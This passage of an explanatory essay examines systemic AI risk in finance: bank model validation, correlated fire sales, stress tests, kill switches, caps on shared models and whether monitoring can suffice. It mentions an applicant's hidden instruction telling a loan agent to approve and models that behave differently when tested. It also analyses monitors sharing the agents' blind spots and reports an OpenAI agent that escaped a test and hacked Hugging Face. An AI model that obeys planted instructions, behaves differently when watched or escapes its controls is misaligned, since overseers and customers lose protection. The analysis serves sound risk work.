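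Supplier updates can make those results out of date. If the supplier changes the model in June, the 3,000 tests from March were run on a version the bank no longer uses. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry group that advises British regulators said firms often have little control over such changes and get short notice. A bank can ask for a fixed version, but suppliers eventually retire old ones. The PRA expects banks to satisfy themselves that a supplier's model has been validated to the same standard as their own. US guidance on suppliers may become looser. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a September 2026 proposal to replace the 2023 text with a less prescriptive one that would also set no enforceable standards.

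If a model's training data is undisclosed, a bank cannot set the model's operating boundaries. It also cannot be sure that a test is new to the model, which is the same problem as in testing LLMs on past crises.

Open-ended use is the hardest problem for agents. The credit model accepts perhaps 20 numbers, but an agent that reads documents may encounter any text, including a hidden instruction from an applicant to approve the loan. If an agent can choose among ten actions at each step of a five-step task, there are 100,000 possible sequences. An agent's risk also changes when the bank gives it access to another system, even if the underlying model stays the same.

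Banks told the Bank of England (2026) that their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as these systems spread. Several wanted to put less weight on a model's inner workings and more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Limits are useful because they work even when nobody understands the model. If software outside an agent stops it from lending more than 1 million a day, the bank can lose at most 1 million on each day's loans. But the limit has to be able to block actions, which Knight Capital's account limit could not do.

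### When every bank's model passes

Even if banks solved all of these problems and every model at every bank were sound, the financial system would not necessarily be sound.

Banks A and B each hold 10 billion of the same bonds, and each uses a model to decide when to sell them. Every billion sold lowers the price by 0.2% until buyers return a few weeks later. A bank that sells all 10 billion in a day pushes the price down by 2% and, because it sells gradually as the price falls, loses 1% on average, or 100 million. Bad news arrives, and both models correctly forecast that the bonds will lose 1.5% of their value. Holding would cost each bank 150 million and selling would cost 100 million, so both models signal a sale.

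Both banks sell on the same day. Their 20 billion of sales lowers the price by 4%, and each bank loses 2% on average, or 200 million. Together they lose 400 million, compared with 300 million if they had done nothing. Other investors who have to value the same bonds that evening record a 4% loss, which may force some of them to sell too.

Neither model was wrong about the news. Their estimates of the cost of selling had also been right in the past, because the two banks had never sold on the same day. Bank A's checks would have gone like this:

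| Step | What bank A finds | Why it misses the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The model, and the other models at A that are linked to it | Bank B's model is not on A's list |
| Rating | High importance, with 10 billion at stake | A high rating brings more tests of A's model only |
| Concept check | Sensible, since the bank sells only when holding costs more | The reasoning is correct for a bank that sells alone |
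| Outcomes | A predicted cost of 1%, and an average of 1% in 40 past sales | B was not selling on any of those days |
| Independent challenge | Someone asks what happens if others sell too | B's holdings and model are confidential |
| Monitoring | An average cost of 1.02% after the joint sale | The loss has already happened, and one bad day barely changes the average |

The best objection is that good validators would ask about other sellers and make the model more cautious. If p is the chance that B sells on the same day, A's expected cost of selling is

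1% + p × 1%,

so A should hold the bonds if p is above one half. But A has no way to estimate p. Its records suggest that p is about zero, and they would still suggest this if B had started using its model last month. If B's validators are equally careful, p also depends on what B expects A to do, as in the run game.

More testing inside each bank would not help supervisors tell whether the system is safe. A knows from its records that it loses 1% of the value of its bonds when it sells 10 billion and B sells none. The records contain nothing about its loss when both banks sell 10 billion. That loss is 2% in this example, but it could have been close to 1% if many more buyers had been waiting for lower prices. Every test at either bank would have had the same result whether that loss was 2% or close to 1%.

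Checks inside banks reduce the failures that start inside one firm, and a system full of bad models would be worse. But some good practices could make banks more likely to sell at the same time. When a model's theory is hard to examine, the US guidance suggests comparing the model with others. If validators everywhere question any result that differs from a popular benchmark, developers may remove the differences that would have led one bank to hold while another sold. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

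### What supervisors collect

The usual reply is that supervisors can see what one bank cannot, because they inspect more than one bank. They now collect more information about AI than they used to. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that US examiners had started asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. They also asked about suppliers, human oversight and "kill switches" that shut a system down. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October the questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed models and whether they could audit their AI agents' decisions.

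State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Their examiners may ask for lists of software, suppliers and approved tools, and for records of recent changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*. Such records can reveal AI that a supplier added in a routine update without the bank noticing.

The PRA has collected model inventories from some banks and found inaccurate entries in them. Banks must give the PRA their annual self-assessments on request but do not have to submit them routinely. The Bank of England also surveys AI use across the financial sector every two years.

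A bank's model inventory mostly lists which tools the bank has and who controls them. A supervisor comparing two banks' inventories could find that both had bought the same model from one supplier, which would be a useful warning. If the banks had built their own models, the supervisor would see two entries from different developers, both validated and both rated as important. But members of the Bank of England's industry group noted that failures can be correlated between firms even when the underlying models differ.

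To find the problem in advance, a supervisor would need to know how many of the bonds each bank held and how each model would respond on the same bad day. Supervisors already collect data on large banks' holdings but not on the models' responses, and the questions examiners have reportedly been asking would not reveal them. A system-wide stress test could reveal them if it ran the banks' actual models.

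Bank supervisors also can't see every seller. If B were a hedge fund, like those that sold in August 2007, the bank guidance wouldn't apply to its model, and A would still lose 200 million.

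## Tests and safeguards for the whole system

Banks A and B could each validate their own model properly and still lose an extra 100 million between them by selling the same bonds on the same day. A regulator can test for this in advance by giving both banks the same bad news, telling each what the other did, and letting them react again.

### Stress tests with several rounds

The Bank of England calls its version of this test the system-wide exploratory scenario. The first one, which ended in 2024, involved about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. It showed, for example, that some funds expected to borrow more in a crisis than the banks were willing to lend them, which a test of a single firm could not have revealed.

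The two banks show how the rounds work. Each holds 10 billion of the bonds, every billion sold lowers the price by 0.2%, and the bad news will cost holders 1.5%. If A sells x billion while B sells y billion, A's loss is

x × 0.1% × (x + y) + (10 − x) × 1.5%,

which is lowest when x = (15 − y) / 2. In the first round each bank assumes that the other sells nothing. After that, each assumes that the other will repeat its last move.

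| Round | Sales by each bank, if it must sell all or nothing | Sales by each bank, if it can sell part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 2 | 0 | 3.8 billion |
| 3 | 10 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 4 | 0 | 4.7 billion |
| Later | Keeps switching | Settles at 5 billion |

At 5 billion each, the banks together lose 250 million, compared with 300 million if both hold and 400 million if both sell everything. So repeated rounds can lead firms to a better plan as well as expose a bad one. But with the all-or-nothing models, a regulator would see no sales if the test stopped after two rounds and a fire sale if it stopped after three.

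A harsher scenario can reveal less than a milder one. Under all-or-nothing selling, the banks hurt themselves by selling together only if the news is worth between 1% and 2% of the bonds' value. If the news is worth 5%, they do better by selling, even at the lower price, so a test using that scenario would miss the problem. Reverse stress testing avoids this by starting from a failure and working back to the conditions that would cause it. Nagaraj and Lee consider it especially useful for AI agents, because nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

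AI could improve these tests. A bank's staff can only predict what they would do in a crisis, but a regulator could put the bank's actual trading program into the test and run it thousands of times. No regulator seems to have done this yet. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reported in October that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide scenario, but that the Bank had not yet decided. The current test covers private markets and should finish in 2027. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which is a different risk from AI agents selling at the same time.

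The Bank has firmer plans for cyberattacks. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), it will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of firms' operational resilience and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would respond to several cyber incidents at once.

A test of real AI agents could still mislead. Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use. The results would also apply only to the model versions tested, and a foreign hedge fund that did not take part could be the largest seller in a real sell-off.

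### What the EU's scientific advisers proposed

Once a test finds a problem, regulators need a way to fix it. Cecchetti and colleagues mapped 11 features of current AI onto their five sources of systemic risk, which include common exposures and debt. Some features affect far more of these sources than others do.

| Feature of AI | Sources of systemic risk it affects | One way it does so |
|---|---|---|
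| Hard to monitor | 5 | Firms cannot see their indirect exposures |
| Few suppliers | 4 | Customers cannot easily switch when one fails |
| Similar models | 4 | Firms react alike, which makes heavy borrowing more dangerous |
| Untested legal status | 1 | A court ruling makes a widely used AI system unusable |
| Impossible to explain | 1 | The discovery of a flaw sets off a run on positions based on the model |

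The map shows how many links each feature has but not how strong they are. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four.

They think regulators' existing tools are probably sufficient if recalibrated, because the risks come from how firms choose to use AI. Their proposals include adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, extending trading halts, and labelling financial products that use AI. They also want central banks to be ready to lend faster and to more kinds of firm. But they accept that supplier concentration and similar models "may require fundamental changes" to the current framework. Those two features affect four of the five sources of risk they identify, so their view that existing tools are probably sufficient seems optimistic.

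### Trading halts and kill switches

Trading halts, or circuit breakers, address tight coupling by stopping trading in an asset when its price passes a set limit, which gives people time to find money and decide whether the price makes sense. The evidence for them includes the five-second pause in the 2010 Flash Crash and a study of EU trading data, cited by Cecchetti and colleagues, in which halts reduced volatility once triggered. Cecchetti and colleagues expect that as AI spreads, regulators will need more frequent halts in more markets and will probably use AI to run them.

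The prospect of a trading halt can also speed up the fall that the halt is meant to stop. A fund that has to raise cash today might lose 5 million if a halt stopped it from selling, while selling immediately rather than gradually would cost it 0.5 million. When the price is far from the limit that triggers a halt and the chance of a halt is 2%, the expected loss from a halt is only 0.1 million, so the fund sells gradually. Near the limit, the chance might be 40% and the expected loss 2 million, so the fund sells at once and pushes the price closer to the limit. Chen and others (2024), cited by Cecchetti and colleagues, found that volatility rises sharply as prices approach a halt.

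Trading halts also work badly when sellers are forced to sell. A pause gives buyers time to arrive, but it does not reduce the debt of a bank that must sell to repay its lenders. And if only one country halts trading, sellers may sell in another.

A kill switch turns off a program rather than a market. Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide limits or switches for use if faulty AI models cause a crash. But the same models may also be buying, so switching them off could make the fall worse. Suppose investors are selling 100 units a minute and buying 80, and the price is falling. If AI agents account for 40 of the sales and 50 of the purchases, switching them all off leaves 60 sales and 30 purchases, and the gap grows from 20 to 30. In experiments by Ross and colleagues, LLM traders kept prices closer to true value until they trusted false comments, so before switching agents off,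 a regulator would need to know whether they had been misled.

Breeden also suggested that designers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. Training might, for instance, penalize an agent for selling into a falling market. That would address the externality directly, but a firm whose agent sold slowly would lose money to firms whose agents sold faster.

### Limits on shared dependence

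Regulators could cap how much of a market relies on one model or supplier. A cap would affect both outages and shared mistakes, but not equally. Suppose one supplier's model directs 70% of trading, three others direct 10% each, and each model's typical error is 1 percentage point. A cap then changes the shares to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%.

| | No cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Trading lost if the largest supplier fails | 70% | 40% |
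| Typical error of the whole market, if the models err independently | 0.72 points | 0.53 points |
| Typical error, if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.87 points | 0.80 points |

Ross and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 for the parts of LLMs' orders that true value did not explain. At that correlation, the cap cuts the market's error by only 8%, but it still cuts the largest outage by almost half.

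There is also a channel that different models don't close. Nagaraj and Lee describe agents that copy one another. If each agent acts on its own information plus λ times the average action of the others, the average response to news grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − λ).

This is the same multiplier as in a cascade of bank failures. If agents trust their own judgement less under stress and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the multiplier rises from 2 to 5, even if every agent uses a different model. Reducing this risk would require changing how agents interact, for example by limiting how much they can see of one another's trades.

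Security is a better reason to cap the number of firms that share a model. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a widely shared model is an attractive target if the attacker's prize grows with the number of users and the cost of the attack does not. An attack that costs 50 million and steals 1 million per firm is profitable against 100 firms but not against 30. Each firm considers only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on prevention, so together they spend too little.

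No regulator has set such a cap for AI models. The Bank of England said in November that the recent Google and Microsoft outages showed the need to avoid relying on one provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). For now, the rules for critical third parties mostly aim to make large suppliers more reliable rather than limit their market shares.

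### Capital charges for correlated models

A bank's choice of model can cost other banks money, and a supervisor could make the bank pay for that through a capital charge, which requires it to hold extra equity. If bank A's sales cost bank B an extra 100 million when the two sell together, and this happens once in five years on average, A's choice of model costs B 20 million a year. If equity costs A 8% a year more than debt, a charge of 250 million would cost A the same amount. A would then have a reason to switch to a model that sells on different days, provided the supervisor removed the charge after the switch.

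To set the charge, the supervisor would have to know how often the two models sell together and how much that moves the price, which only a system-wide test could estimate. Cecchetti and colleagues propose an easier approach, in which supervisors raise a bank's requirements if they judge its use or oversight of AI to be imprudent. That addresses bad management at one bank, but two well-managed banks with matching models would face no added requirements.

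More equity helps even if nobody has measured the correlation. In the example of ten banks with 95 of debt and 5 of equity each, the severe cascade had a branching ratio of 1.52 after the first round. If the banks had started with 90 of debt and 10 of equity, and aimed to keep that proportion, the ratio would have been

0.0001 × (90 / 10) × 910 = 0.82,

and the cascade would have faded. This protection works whether people or AI start the selling. It would do little about an outage, though, and nothing about hedge funds that bank rules don't cover. Raising the charge during a crisis could also force banks to sell. Capital policy in Britain is currently moving the other way for reasons unrelated to AI. In November the Bank of England set out plans to lower requirements for lenders that focus on the domestic market.

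Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest that AI suppliers should bear some of the losses their products cause. This needs clear rules on who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm, and these don't exist yet. If suppliers or banks bought insurance against AI failures, the insurers could end up with a large concentration of the same risk.

### Monitoring which models firms use

Caps, charges and kill switches all depend on knowing which models firms use. The best public source in Britain is the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. In the fourth survey, published on 26 October 2026, 86% of 196 respondents used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The respondents and questions had changed since the 2024 survey, so the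 results are not directly comparable.

A register would be more useful if it listed the underlying model, its version and the amount of money it controls for each important decision. Knowing that 80% have agents does not show whether those agents would sell the same bonds. EU trading rules already require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but not which developer's model is behind the algorithm.

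The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses are valuable because serious failures are rare. If there are 100 near misses for each serious failure, a sector that has one serious failure every 20 years would have about five near misses a year. This works only if firms report them, and a firm may prefer to keep quiet about a problem that caused it no loss.

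Publishing a list of the most widely used models would help attackers choose a target and might encourage smaller firms to copy their rivals. The labels that Cecchetti and colleagues propose for AI-driven funds pose a similar risk, since investors who heard of a flaw in one model would know which funds to leave. Regulators could avoid most of this harm by collecting details of firms' models privately and publishing only totals.

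### Can monitoring ever be enough?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that it cannot. In their mathematical model, only prevention in advance can reduce the risk that agents share because they run on one model. They begin with a single agent, for which

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

The blast radius is how far the harm reaches. Severity depends on how much of the harm the firm can find and repair:

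severity = size of harm × (1 − share detected × share repaired).

An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, has a 9.5% chance of taking at least one harmful action in a day. If such an action takes 10,000 from each of 50 accounts, and the firm detects 90% of the harm and can repair 80% of what it detects, the expected harm is about 13,000 a day. If nobody can repair any of it, the expected harm is about 48,000 a day, and better detection doesn't lower it.

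When many firms' agents run on one model, a fault in the model reaches all of them. Adding agents doesn't dilute this shared risk, just as adding lenders doesn't remove the errors they have in common. Nagaraj and Lee then give irreversible, system-wide events a rate Λ, so that the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT).

If Λ is 2% a year, that chance is 18% over ten years. Prevention that cut Λ to 0.5% would reduce the chance to 5%. In the model, monitoring and intervening while the agents run does not change Λ.

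The conclusion follows largely from the model's assumptions. One is that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. Another, commit-exogeneity, is roughly that controls used while agents are running don't change how often the agents pass the point of no return. If nobody can stop or undo an action, the only remedy left is to remove the ability to perform it. The mathematics shows that this holds in many settings, including against deliberate attackers, but not that real agents meet the assumptions. The numbers are only illustrative, so the model gives no estimate of Λ, which could be 2% a year or far below 0.01%.

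Trades, payments and grid switching meet the assumptions to different degrees.

| Action | Can a check stop it in time? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share trade | Yes, software can block an order before it reaches the exchange | Partly, since exchanges cancel some clearly mistaken trades and a firm can trade back at a loss |
| Card payment | Yes | Often, through a refund |
| Large payment between banks | Yes, until the bank releases it | Not after settlement, unless the recipient agrees |
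| Planned switching on a power grid | Yes, operators can simulate the result first | Usually, if nothing else has tripped |
| Automatic disconnection of a line | No, it takes hundredths of a second | Operators can reconnect the line, but perhaps not before others fail |

For most single actions, therefore, the assumption that review cannot intercept them is too strong. A bank that holds an agent's payments for an hour can catch mistakes before the payments become final, which lowers Λ. Nagaraj and Lee could call the hold prevention because it is built in beforehand, but then much of what firms call monitoring would also count as prevention.

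Nagaraj and Lee include an irrevocable payment among the irreversible harms that no reserve can make good. Even if the payment is final, a bank's capital can cover the lost money. Leaked customer data is a better example, because no reserve can make it secret again.

The assumptions fit chain reactions better than single actions. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices, but they could not undo the decisions that the crash had led other investors to make. Once Spain's generators had begun to disconnect in April 2025, no review could have been done in time. A check that examines each action separately could approve every action in a chain reaction, as the checks at banks A and B would have done.

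Monitors can also share the blind spots of the agents they watch. If ten monitors run on the same model as the agents, and that model fails to recognise 1% of harmful actions as harmful, all ten will miss that 1%. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar lower limit on how much monitors miss.

In practice, their result suggests that firms should first identify the actions that are too fast to check and impossible to undo, and keep agents from taking those alone. This advice is useful whatever the value of Λ. Their recommendation to limit shared dependence on any one model needs more evidence, because its benefit depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

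### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities. In June 2026 it published 12 draft practices for firms that adopt AI, followed by the final version on 15 October. Four practices concern firm-wide governance, and eight cover AI systems from selection to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

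The FSB's final text is stricter about agents. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Policymakers had worried about incidents such as one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

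The FSB cannot bind firms or governments, and according to the slides for its July briefing, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it did not intend to create an international standard. The practices are mainly for boards and senior managers, so they improve control inside each firm. None of the reported changes would require anyone to check whether two firms' agents would sell at the same time.

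### The case against acting now

Some evidence suggests that regulators can wait to act. On 1 April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, though it warned that this could change rapidly, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. No AI system's decisions have caused a financial crisis. Large capital charges or caps would therefore impose definite costs to prevent a harm that may never occur.

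By November the committee was more concerned. The Bank of England reported that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and groups of them. But those incidents are evidence about AI agents in general and don't show that agents have already put markets at risk.

Waiting for better evidence is a particularly weak approach here because there is only one financial system to observe. Ten years without an AI-driven crisis would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only an annual chance of crisis above about 26%. A rule that cost 100 million a year and prevented a 20 billion crisis would be worth having if the chance of that crisis were above 0.5% a year, but ten years without one would not be enough to tell whether the chance was zero, 0.5% or 5%.

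On its own, that argument would justify expensive precautions against any disaster that nobody can rule out. It works better as a reason to begin with measures that produce evidence, such as tests of actual models and reports of near misses. These cost much less than capital charges, and regulators can drop them if they find nothing.

Delay can also deprive firms of AI's benefits, some of which are protective. The FSB asks firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including a weaker ability to detect cyberattacks. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that rules introduced too early can slow development, while rules introduced too late may come after authorities have lost control. They recommend phasing rules in and revising them often, which suits a fast-changing technology but makes it harder for banks to plan.

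Rules can also make firms more alike. Suppose every bank followed the FSB's advice by adopting the same consultant's template, under which agents must ask for approval whenever prices fall 5%. A 5% fall would then stop all the agents at once, including those that were buying. The FSB's wording lets each firm set its own triggers, which should help, but firms tend to copy accepted practice. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the four largest suppliers of risk management systems already have more than half of that market. Regulators could ask for a result, such as proof that a firm's agents can stop safely, and let firms choose how to achieve it.

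### When supervisors use the same AI

Supervisors will need their own AI to monitor firms that act at machine speed. Breeden has described agents that search for ways a crisis could start, possibly using a "digital twin" that simulates how firms in the financial system interact. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities might also use AI to manage emergency lending faster than people can.

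If a supervisor uses the same model as the banks, it may miss the same problems. Suppose a bank's AI misses a given flaw 5% of the time, and so does the supervisor's. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.25% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 2.6% of the time, about ten times as often. The supervisor might also lose its tools when it most needs them. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, a supervisor that relied on them would have lost access on the same day as the banks it supervised.

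Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that supervisors build their own AI infrastructure where possible. Otherwise they could depend on the industry's assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before 2008. Because building it is expensive and authorities have to compete with large banks and technology companies for staff, Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest that countries share the cost. But supervisors' own AI may not be very independent of the industry's, since accurate models from unrelated developers often make the same mistakes. A model shared by many supervisors would also give them all the same blind spots. Supervisors could get more independence for less money by having experienced staff and simple models check some of the AI's conclusions.

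The report by Cecchetti and colleagues is a small example of why such checks are needed. They disclose that its executive summary began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, which they edited extensively. The summary lists the features of AI "in order of importance". In the body of the report, they order the features by how many sources of systemic risk each one affects, and they caution that this does not show how intense the risks are. The mistake could have come from the AI or from the editing, but a supervisor who read only the summary would think the features were ranked by how dangerous they are.
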